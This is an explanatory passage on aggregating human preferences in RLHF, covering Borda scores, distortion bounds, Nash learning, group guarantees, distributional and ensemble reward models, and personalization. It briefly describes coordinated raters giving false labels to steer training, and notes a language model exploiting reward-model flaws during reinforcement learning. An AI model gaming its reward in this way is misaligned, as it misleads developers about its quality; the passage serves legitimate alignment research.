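Under Borda, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving false answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses abc and the other 40% rank them bca. If everyone answers honestly, a beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response b beats a only 40% of the time but beats c every time, so its Borda score is 70% and it comes first.

The raters who want a to win already choose it every time, so they can't help a by voting for it more often. They can instead lower b's score by falsely claiming to prefer c to b, even though that comparison doesn't include a. If just over a third of them do this, b's win rate against c falls below 80%, b's Borda score falls below 60%, and a comes first.

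A single rater would have almost no effect on a large dataset, and paid workers usually have little reason to care which response wins. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, because some may care strongly about how the chatbot discusses a political party or a product. An organised group could exploit the rule, and its labels would be hard to distinguish from honest ones because preferring c to b is a reasonable opinion.

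## How far the trained model can fall short of average utility

Ranking responses by Borda score instead of average utility does little harm if the response that training favours is nearly as good for people as the best one. In that case, a developer can keep treating the pool as one noisy rater. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large the loss in average utility can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

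### Measuring the loss

Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here β measures how strongly a rater's choices depend on utility, and it is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty. At β = 4.6, a rater picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time.

A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. This definition assumes unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

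If all the labels came from one noisy rater, the distortion would be 1, because unlimited independent answers would reveal that rater's utility gaps and the developer could pick the best response. But labels pooled from many raters don't reveal the raters' average utility gaps.

So the loss comes from pooling, and the noise reduces it. In classic voting theory, where voters never choose randomly, the distortion of even the best randomised rules grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and Borda's distortion has no upper bound. With Bradley–Terry noise, the bound depends only on β, however many responses there are.

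### The loss that no method can avoid

When each rater gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Rater picks a perfect response over a worthless one | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose labels carry no information about what people want. Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 poems. About 20% of raters get a utility of 1 from one special poem and nothing from the others. The remaining raters get nothing from the special poem and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group picks the special poem 99.3% of the time and the second group rejects it 62.2% of the time, so with the right group sizes the special poem wins exactly half its comparisons.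 The other 99 poems tie with each other, so every pair splits 50–50 and the developer can only guess which poem is special.

The special poem has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. A guess will nearly always be one of the others, which gives people about 40% of the average utility they would get from the special poem. With more poems and a majority that cares even less, the ratio between the two averages approaches 2.53.

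This again happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At β = 5, a preference of 1 is ten times as strong as a preference of 0.1 but moves a rater's choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

If raters give two or more linked answers, a cleverer method might find the special poem from patterns in each person's choices. But the limit still applies to any method, including Borda, that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

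### Borda and RLHF

Borda's distortion is at most the square of the best possible guarantee, and for large β it is at least about β. Borda does worse than the optimum because its winner only has to do well against the average opponent. The proof must account for the bend in the curve twice, first between the winner and its opponents and then between those opponents and the best response.

These limits apply to RLHF if nothing restricts how far training can move the language model. In practice developers do restrict it, and under a KL limit RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. Suppose nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from poem C, 1/β from poem A and 0 from poem B, while a tiny minority gets 1 from B and 0 from the other two. Almost every comparison involving A or B is against C, which almost always wins. The scores of A and B then depend on their rare wins, and the minority's votes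 can give B slightly more of these than A.

This matters only if the trained model can't write C. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. A modest KL limit lets training shift probability between A and B but not to C, so the model ends up writing B, which is useless to nearly everyone. With β at 5 and a minority of 2.5%, A's average utility is about 8 times B's. With β at 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough for this to happen, and the ratio is 500.

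RLHF's distortion is unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs in which the two responses aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this is a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They haven't shown that its rankings are badly wrong.

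Later results for RLHF are much more favorable. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) studied a version that clips extreme reward scores before training the language model on them. They found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and the responses the starting model writes. In one representative setting, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is an upper limit on the log of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. When the two sources match, distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

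This is reassuring for developers who have raters compare the starting model's own responses. Developers who reuse comparisons between other models' responses risk a larger loss, although Oko and colleagues describe the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

### Training as a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, reaches the best possible guarantee without giving each response a score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes its two steps. The developer first fits a model that predicts the win rate of one response over another. The language model then plays a game in which it and an opponent each write a response to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers its response.

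The goal of training is to find the strategy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. Both players have the same options, so this strategy wins at least half the time on average against any rival. In practice, the language model plays against versions of itself.

With a fixed list of responses and no KL limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a response at random, using probabilities that no other choice of probabilities beats on average. In the earlier pool, where a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time, the maximal lottery picks a and c 42% of the time each and b 15% of the time. Adding an exact copy of c put b first under Borda, but here it only divides c's 42% between the two copies. Near-copies can still change the result, as Halpern and colleagues note.

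Munos and colleagues also argued that Nash learning can produce more varied responses than training on rewards. That's true of this cycle, but when one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, however narrow the majority. The medium-length summary beat both its rivals with 50.3% of the vote, so a model trained by Nash learning without a KL limit would write it every time, even though it had the lowest average utility.

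The proof of the guarantee is short. At β = 5, a straight-line bound on the logistic curve gives, for any pool of Bradley–Terry raters,

win rate of X over Y ≤ ½ + 1.25 × (average utility of X) − 0.493 × (average utility of Y)

where 1.25 is the slope of a rater's choice probability at a gap of zero, and 0.493 is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Let X be the Nash-trained model and Y the model with the highest average utility. X wins at least half the time, so 1.25 times its average utility must be at least 0.493 times Y's. Dividing gives a distortion of at most 2.53, which is exactly the limit that no method can beat.

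The argument holds for any starting model, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs, as long as the developer learns every win rate. It compares the trained model with the best model within the same KL limit. For the medium-length summary, rescaling the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 gives a β of 4 and a guarantee of 2.07. The actual loss was a factor of 1.33.

### Who bears the loss

Average utility can be high even when one group does badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the total loss, while *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss differs between participants or groups.

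*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the guarantee to groups of users. A chatbot with information about a user, such as their age or expertise, can answer differently for different people. If half of users want only response A and half want only response B, any policy that treats all users the same gives an average utility of ½, but a chatbot with information about which response each user wants can reach 1.

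Training separately on each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because a user in two groups, such as a 30-year-old coffee expert, still gets only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm keeps a lottery for every group. When a new user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, collects one comparison, and uses the result to update each of those lotteries and its weight in the mix. With enough users, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The required number of users grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups require more users.

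A group gets a much better guarantee if its members agree. When nearly all of them share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to write it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the original distortion limit still applies.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing 16 personas. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. These are the average distortions for the worst-off group, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

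| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The group-based algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, training on the whole population left the worst-off group further from its best result than not training at all. Training raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. Skipping training was a bad idea for the sky answers, two of which were factually wrong.

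The simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, except for ties. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee, but the losses were modest. Nash learning's figures were similar, at 1.27 and 1.32, when Brodkey and colleagues added noise by setting β to 4. These results are weak evidence about chatbots, because the menus are tiny and the researchers chose some of the groups for having tastes that differed from the average. They do suggest that ordinary disagreement does much less damage than the disagreement in the proofs' populations.

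### Borda scores in opinion surveys

Shirali and colleagues looked for the problem in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda order. In 136 questions (9%), it could change the top choice. In half of the questions where the order could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change it.

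Pew's respondents picked one answer from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the researchers had to estimate their rewards. They divided people by party leaning and assumed that everyone in a group had the same rewards and chose by Luce's rule. An option's reward is then the log of the share of the group that chose it, plus a constant. If 60% of Republicans chose one option and 10% chose another, the first option's reward is higher by ln 6, or about 1.8. The researchers then used these rewards to calculate what each group's pairwise win rates would be.

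This treats each party as one noisy rater, so the analysis captures disagreement between parties but treats disagreement within them as noise.

On one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda ranked "not too likely" first, though it was the second or third choice of each group. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the top choice among Republicans. A moderate change in the sampling also changed Borda's winner.

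But Shirali and colleagues found that the Borda order matched the order by average reward for most questions, perhaps because the parties often gave similar answers. The order is fragile for the 306 questions, but a model trained on them would not necessarily serve people badly, and a small change in order may reduce utility very little.

### Is average utility the right target?

Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for a model that serves a varied population. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also adopts average utility as the target, on the grounds that social welfare is the sum of people's utilities. Supporters of other targets dispute that premise.

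Shirali and colleagues give a better argument in Proposition 3.1, where they prove that only weighted averages keep the same ranking when a constant is added to all of one person's utilities.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, response A gives everyone a utility of 2, while response B gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but A is better if the aim is to help the worst-off group or to maximise the product of utilities (Nash welfare). If both responses gave the other half 5 more, A would give the two halves 2 and 7, and B would give them 3 and 6. B would then have both the higher minimum and the higher product. Nobody's choices would change, so the developer could not learn from any set of labels which response these rules favour.

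The same objection applies to distortion, because a ratio depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the medium-length example, the best summary has 1.33 times the average utility of the medium one. If everyone's utilities were 10 points higher, the labels would be the same but the ratio would be 1.03. A distortion of 2.5 is alarming only if zero utility corresponds to something real, such as a response that is worthless to the person who gets it.

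Equal weights aren't quite neutral either, because labels measure utility gaps in units of each rater's noise. If two people care equally but one answers more consistently, so that their fitted gaps are twice as large, that person counts double in the average.

Some developers may still prefer Borda, despite its bias towards bland responses, because it favours broadly acceptable ones. When everyone has to share one model, there's a good case for a response that no group strongly objects to. But a Borda winner is acceptable only relative to a particular list of alternatives, and the Pew results show how easily the list can matter.

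Majority rule, which Nash learning extends to cycles, counts each person once in every comparison, however strongly they feel. It doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, and it makes sense even if people have no stable utilities to average. Shirali and colleagues accept that in such cases the target may have to be defined by choice probabilities instead of rewards. But under majority rule, a barely interested majority can overrule a minority with much at stake, like the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants.

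Protecting the worst-off group would help those students if the developer could identify them. Proposition 3.1 shows only that this aim needs information that pairwise labels don't provide, such as ratings on a scale that means the same to everyone. Brodkey and colleagues describe a compromise by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami (2026), which maximises the average while keeping each protected group's utility above a minimum. This compromise uses separate feedback from those groups, which a pool of anonymous labels can't provide.

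## Training methods that model the population

To protect a minority, or to average everyone's utilities correctly, a developer needs a model of how raters differ. The methods are easiest to compare by the labels they need. Some work with anonymous labels, others need a record of which labels came from the same rater, and one needs every type of rater to label every comparison. Methods that need less data rely more on assumptions, so they can produce a detailed but false model of the population.

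### A mean and a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for anonymous labels. Their reward model gives each response a whole distribution of utilities, which represents how its value varies with hidden context such as the rater's identity or instructions. In the simpler version the distribution is normal, with a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the loss for one label is

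loss = −ln Φ((m(chosen) − m(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

This version is Thurstone's law with a separate amount of noise for each response. The other, categorical version divides the utility scale into evenly spaced values and predicts the probability of each, so it can represent a response that some raters like and others dislike, with none in between.

Giving each response its own spread can correct some of the rankings that an ordinary reward model gets wrong. In an earlier example with three responses, A was worth slightly more than B on average but was much harder to judge, so that model ranked B above A. The normal version can match all three win rates, and it ranks A first.

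Of two normal distributions, the one with the higher mean produces the larger draw more than half the time, so a model that fits the win rates with normal distributions always gives the higher mean to the majority's choice. It would still rank the information about Pell Grants too low, because 80% of users would rather not see it. The categorical version could represent those users correctly, with an 80% chance that the utility is −1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. But the labels would fit just as well if the minority's utility were 1 instead of 10.

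Both versions also treat the utilities of two responses as independent, although the same rater judges both. Suppose raters vary widely in how much they like rhyme, so the utilities of two rhyming poems each have a standard deviation of 3 across raters. If every rater finds one poem better by 0.1, that poem wins every comparison between the two, but the formula predicts a win rate of 51%. To fit the labels, the model has to shrink the spreads, which hides the disagreement about rhyme.

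To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

explained variance = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A value of 1 means that hidden context makes no difference. The experiments used Anthropic's comparisons with the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and the two combined.

| Training labels | Explained variance, normal version | Explained variance, categorical version |
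|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two instructions lowered the figure in both versions, as it should. But the categorical version also gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, so a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret a single figure. The measure also can't distinguish a divided pool from one unsure rater, because noise and real disagreement widen the distributions in the same way.

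A developer can use the distributions to make training more cautious by maximising a low quantile of utility instead of the mean. The 1% quantile of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is m − 2.33s. A harmful but informative answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would score −3.7, and a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score −0.7, so training would favour the refusal despite its lower mean. The table shows how often reward models trained on both kinds of label preferred a harmful answer on the prompts designed to defeat safety training, and how often they preferred the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts.

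| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions of the distributional model did worse than the ordinary reward model until the researchers switched to the low quantile. The categorical version's harmful preferences then fell from 60 to 25 out of 187, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The test only compared scores for existing answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

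### Ensembles that vote like the raters

A developer can also fit several reward models and treat each one as a voter. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* develops this idea. Each reward model has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the predicted win rate of A over B is the total weight of the models that score A higher. For the goldfish poems, a model that likes couplets with a weight of 0.7 and a model that likes jokes with a weight of 0.3 give the right split. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

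average of (predicted win rate − actual win rate)² ≤ ε

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. A typical error of 10 percentage points corresponds to an ε of 0.01.

The researchers prove that the ensemble needs only on the order of 1/ε reward models, however large the population. The reason is that if a developer could pick k raters at random and copy their preferences exactly, the share who preferred A would have an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true win rate. This error is at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 models must achieve an ε of 0.01.

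Finding the best ensemble is much harder than showing that it exists. When there is only one prompt and the developer knows all the win rates exactly, a perfectly calibrated ensemble exists, and its size grows with the square of the number of responses. But the researchers prove that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP, because such an algorithm could also check whether win rates are compatible with some pool of consistent rankings, which is NP-hard.

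In practice they build an approximate ensemble in stages. They train the first reward model to match the share of raters who chose each response. They then calculate the ensemble's remaining error on each comparison, train another model on those errors and readjust all the weights. For the goldfish poems, a first model that prefers A predicts a win rate of 100%, which is 30 points too high. The second model's target is −0.3, so it learns to prefer B. The best weights are 0.7 for the first model and 0.3 for the second.

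This method requires several labels on each comparison, but it doesn't require knowing who gave them. The researchers trained ensembles of eight reward models on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 labels per comparison. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six.

That single model is a weak baseline, though, because the researchers assume that it gives the majority's choice a probability of 100%. On the goldfish poems, it predicts 100% for A, a squared error of 0.09, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.85 predicts 70% and has no error. The ensemble's real advantage is that it contains several different rankings, each of which can be used to train a different language model. When the researchers had every reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the rankings clearly differed, though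 they differed less for the dataset of Reddit summaries.

An ensemble can match every win rate without resembling the real population. If every rater is unsure about the goldfish poems and picks A 70% of the time, the ensemble represents them as two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

It can also misrepresent raters who are consistent. In the earlier example of three poems where every pair split 50–50, half the pool might rank them abc and half cba, or half might rank them bca and half acb. An ensemble that copies either pool is perfectly calibrated for both. But if a developer trains one language model on each ranking, the models will write a and c for the first pool, and b and a for the second. The researchers acknowledge that the true population can't be recovered from pairwise labels, and they aim only for an ensemble that fits the labels.

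They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing too much calibration, but this guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the majority includes 63% of raters on average, so even a model that always sides with the majority disagrees with a random rater 37% of the time. To count as an outlier, a model must disagree with raters at least twice as often as the best model does, plus an allowance for calibration error. If the typical error is 10 percentage points, the allowance is at least 30 points, which puts the threshold above 100%, so no model could qualify.

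### Grades as anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that pairwise labels alone can't determine the means and standard deviations in the version of distributional preference learning that uses normal distributions. This is because the predicted win rates stay the same if you add the same number to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

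This does limited damage, because neither change affects the order of the means, the order of the low quantiles or the explained variance. The larger problem is that raters only compare responses to the same prompt. The multiplier could therefore differ between prompts, so a developer can't tell from the labels which prompts divide people most. Many datasets also have only one pair per prompt, so the developer has to estimate two means and two spreads from a single win rate.

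Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two yes-or-no grades for each response, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Let t₁ and t₂ be the utilities a response must reach to earn each grade. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares of raters who give each grade, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are −1 and 1. If 84% of raters call a poem at least acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 3.9. The grades determine the mean and standard deviation without any comparisons, as long as raters mean the same thing by "acceptable" and "good". The training loss is the pairwise loss plus a weighted loss for predicting the grades.

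Few preference datasets include such grades, so the researchers got them from AI models. Using MultiPref and grades from Skywork, an existing reward model, they trained a model that picked the better response 82.1% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the normal version without grades and 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, a version with grades from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

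Some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model, since the rival methods didn't receive that model's grades. Grades from a single AI judge also don't measure how much human opinions vary. The spreads were still useful for picking the best of several responses with the reward model, where scoring by a lower quantile gave better results. Reinforcement learning also stayed stable with the grades, whereas the normal version, without them, soon led the language model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

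### Correcting DPO with linked labels

If a developer knows which labels came from the same rater, pairs of answers can show roughly how much utility gaps vary across the pool. Shirali and colleagues use this variance, V, in a method called first-order corrected DPO. Ordinary DPO predicts a win rate of σ(h), where h is the difference inside its loss. The corrected version predicts

σ(h) + (α/2) × σ″(h) × V

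where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and α controls the strength of the correction. When h is positive, σ″ is negative, so the correction pulls the predicted win rate down towards 50%. Training then has to choose a larger h to match the labels.

For the couplet and joke lovers, the gap between poems a and b averages 1.5, with a variance of 2.25. Ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.98 from the 72.6% win rate. With α at 1 and the correct variance, the corrected version learns 1.59, much closer to the average.

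The approximation fails when preferences are strong and opposed. With h at 2 and V at 25, the formula gives a probability of −12%, so the researchers have to set a small positive minimum. In their simulation, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses, and the correction moved the model towards the responses with the highest average utility. In theory, α should be 1, but larger values worked better. A developer who doesn't know the true average utility would find it hard to choose α.

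### Inferring what kind of rater gave the labels

Latent-variable models estimate something unrecorded about each rater, such as a taste for long answers, and use it to predict their preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. One reads several labels by the same rater and produces a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z, that summarises the rater's tastes. The other is a reward model that takes z as an extra input. The loss for one label is

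loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(distribution of z given the rater's labels ‖ standard distribution)

with z drawn from the first network's distribution. The KL term stops the first network from storing arbitrary details about each rater. For a new user, the developer collects a few labels and estimates z without retraining.

Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. In the other datasets, each user judged responses by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how accurately models built on GPT-2 predicted the users' choices.

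| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, only where the users disagree | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two users with different priorities | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four users with different priorities | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The benefit on ordinary data is likely to be smaller than these figures suggest. In the two datasets about priorities, the researchers removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so with two users, a model that gives everyone the same answer can't do better than about 50%. The advantage also shrank from 25 points to 8 with four users. Real people's tastes don't fall into such neat types.

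EM-DPO, from the work by Chidambaram and colleagues on three-way choices, assumes a fixed number of rater types. It alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a language model for each type, giving more weight to labels from raters who probably belong to that type. Suppose two types are equally common, and their current models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to a rater's label. The rater then has a 75% chance of being the first type. A second label with the same probabilities raises that chance to 90%, so knowing which labels came from the same rater makes the types much easier to tell apart.

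*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this approach to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. Shirali and colleagues point out that EM-DPO adds a lot of complexity and isn't guaranteed to find the right types without further assumptions. A related method, *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), estimates the type separately for each comparison, so it can use anonymous labels, but its types may not correspond to groups of people.

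### Learning about a rater from a few answers

When a developer has only a few answers from someone, a model fitted to them alone will mostly learn noise. Shrinkage is a standard statistical remedy that combines the individual's estimate with the population average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to ratings from 0 to 100, assuming that

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

with a separate slope and offset for each rater. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

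variance across raters / (variance across raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose offsets have a variance of 100 across raters and each rating has a noise variance of 400. After four ratings, the estimate of a rater's offset has an error variance of 100, so it gets a weight of one half. If the estimate is 12 above average, the model uses 6. After 16 ratings, the weight rises to 0.8.

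For 1,394 raters in PRISM, shrinkage reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%. With fewer than five ratings per rater, the pooled model was the better choice. Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage required about 20 ratings per rater to match the pooled model. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj warns that people with unusual views may be disadvantaged.

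The method does little for pairwise preferences. A rater's slope doesn't change the order of the responses as long as it is positive, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which cancel out when a rater compares two responses. Shrinkage here captures how generously people use a rating scale, not which kinds of response they prefer. On MultiPref the prediction error fell by only 0.5%.

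Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer several of a person's choices as examples and have it predict the next one without retraining. They prove that a transformer with one layer of linear attention can remain wrong about some people however many examples it sees. This transformer averages the differences between chosen and rejected responses, then converts the average to a preference with a fixed linear formula.

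Suppose one person values rhyme at 1 and another at 4, and each compares poems that differ only in whether they rhyme. The first picks the rhyming poem 73% of the time and the second 98%. If the formula is right for the first person, it predicts 89% for the second. The paper's abstract describes adaptation from pairwise labels as insufficient for transformers in general, but the theorem is about this simple design. Ordinary logistic regression can recover both people's weights from enough linked labels.

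Sun and colleagues propose using response times as well as choices, because response times indicate how strong a preference is. In a simulation with GPT-2, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar types of people from 69% to 88% but lowered it on familiar types from 93% to 91%. With 42 real people choosing between foods, accuracy on people unlike those in the training data rose from 63% to 71% when the model saw 16 examples. The theory requires averaging choices and times over several people with the same preferences, so a developer would first have to find such people.

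### When every type labels every comparison

With much richer data, Shirali and colleagues can train a language model directly on average utility. They assume a known set of n equally common types of rater, each following a Bradley–Terry model, and collect one label from each type on every comparison. Their consensus loss uses a comparison only when all n labels agree:

loss = −ln σ(n × h)

where h is DPO's difference between the chosen and rejected responses. This works because of how probabilities multiply. The odds that a rater picks A over B are exp(gap), so the odds that everyone picks A, as against everyone picking B, are exp(sum of the gaps). The sum is n times the average gap, which is what the developer wants to learn.

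In the three-summary example, pooled training wrongly ranked the medium summary above the long one. Raters who love long summaries prefer the long one by 3 points, and the other two types prefer the medium one by 1 point each. If one rater of each type compares the two, all three choose the long summary 6.9% of the time and the medium one 2.5% of the time. Those odds are e to 1, so the log-odds are 1, and dividing by the three raters gives the correct average gap of one third of a point in favour of the long summary.

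The other 91% of comparisons are useless for this loss. Unanimity becomes even rarer with more types. The method depends heavily on the noise following the Bradley–Terry model. If every rater also answered at random on 10% of comparisons, the estimated gap in this example would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. If raters never made mistakes, people with opposite preferences would never agree, and the developer would learn nothing about the pair.

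Shirali and colleagues tested the loss on Anthropic's comparisons, relabelled by three simulated types of rater who liked long, short or medium-length text. Compared with training on ordinary anonymous labels, the consensus loss raised agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they kept drawing new labels for each comparison until all three types agreed. In the summary example, that would take about 32 labels on average, compared with one for the ordinary method.

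Using the disagreements too would be better, but the researchers prove that direct training cannot do this with more than three types. If a loss depends on the responses only through the trained and starting models' probabilities, and is sure to find the right answer given unlimited data, it must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. Those probabilities represent only the average gap, but the chance of a particular disagreement depends on each type's own gap.

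A developer can avoid this problem by training a separate reward model for each type of rater, averaging their scores, and using the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This method uses all the labels, but it takes more compute and storage, and the developer must be able to identify each rater's type.

### Using a fitted population

Averaging is appropriate when everyone has to share one model and the developer wants to maximise average utility, but it is difficult to put different people's scores on the same scale. Poddar and colleagues had this problem in their robot simulations, where some users' scores had a much larger range than others'. They replaced each score with the probability that the user would prefer that option to a random alternative. This works well for training a personalised model, but averaging these probabilities across the population gives the Borda score again,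 as does averaging the votes in a perfectly calibrated ensemble.

Personalising a model avoids comparing people's utilities, but the developer has to learn something about each user. Raj found demographics were a poor substitute for individual answers in PRISM. Of six characteristics, only gender had a clear relationship with how people used the rating scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. In Poddar and colleagues' robot simulations, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. Too much personalisation can also reinforce people's biases, which is one reason given for keeping pairwise-calibrated ensembles small.

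Sampling from the ensemble preserves variety, which is useful for creative writing across many requests. For each request, the developer picks a language model at random in proportion to its weight, so 70% of goldfish poems have couplets and 30% have the joke. But if each user gets one poem, only 58% receive the kind they prefer (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if every poem has couplets.

Showing both poems would satisfy everyone willing to read both. The chatbot could also combine several answers into one, which suits advice or policy questions better than poetry. On some contested subjects, a neutral answer may be better than a faithful sample of public opinion.

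Avoiding risk makes sense when a bad response could do serious harm, as in the test with dangerous prompts. But scoring responses by a low quantile penalises any that divide people, including those with information that a minority badly needs. In the college-admissions example, the 1% quantile for information about Pell Grants is −1, so a risk-averse model would omit it in favour of a response worth 0 to everyone.

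### When to model one rater

A single-rater model is better when raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. A population model would then split raters into groups based on noise, and the developer might train a separate chatbot for each group. Under the decision rule from Saravanan and colleagues, a developer should treat variation as noise when persistent disagreement and abstentions are both low.

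Raters may also want the same thing but differ in how carefully they answer, which is often the case for questions with a correct answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models users as either attentive or casual, and estimates their attentiveness with the same kind of alternating algorithm as EM-DPO. If 30% of raters prefer a response with a wrong date, the developer should correct those labels rather than train the model to repeat the mistake in 30% of its answers.

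Even when raters' tastes differ, there may be too little data to model them. A developer with one anonymous label per comparison can't check whether the rater types in a fitted population are real. They would probably learn more by asking some of the same raters again than by training eight reward models.
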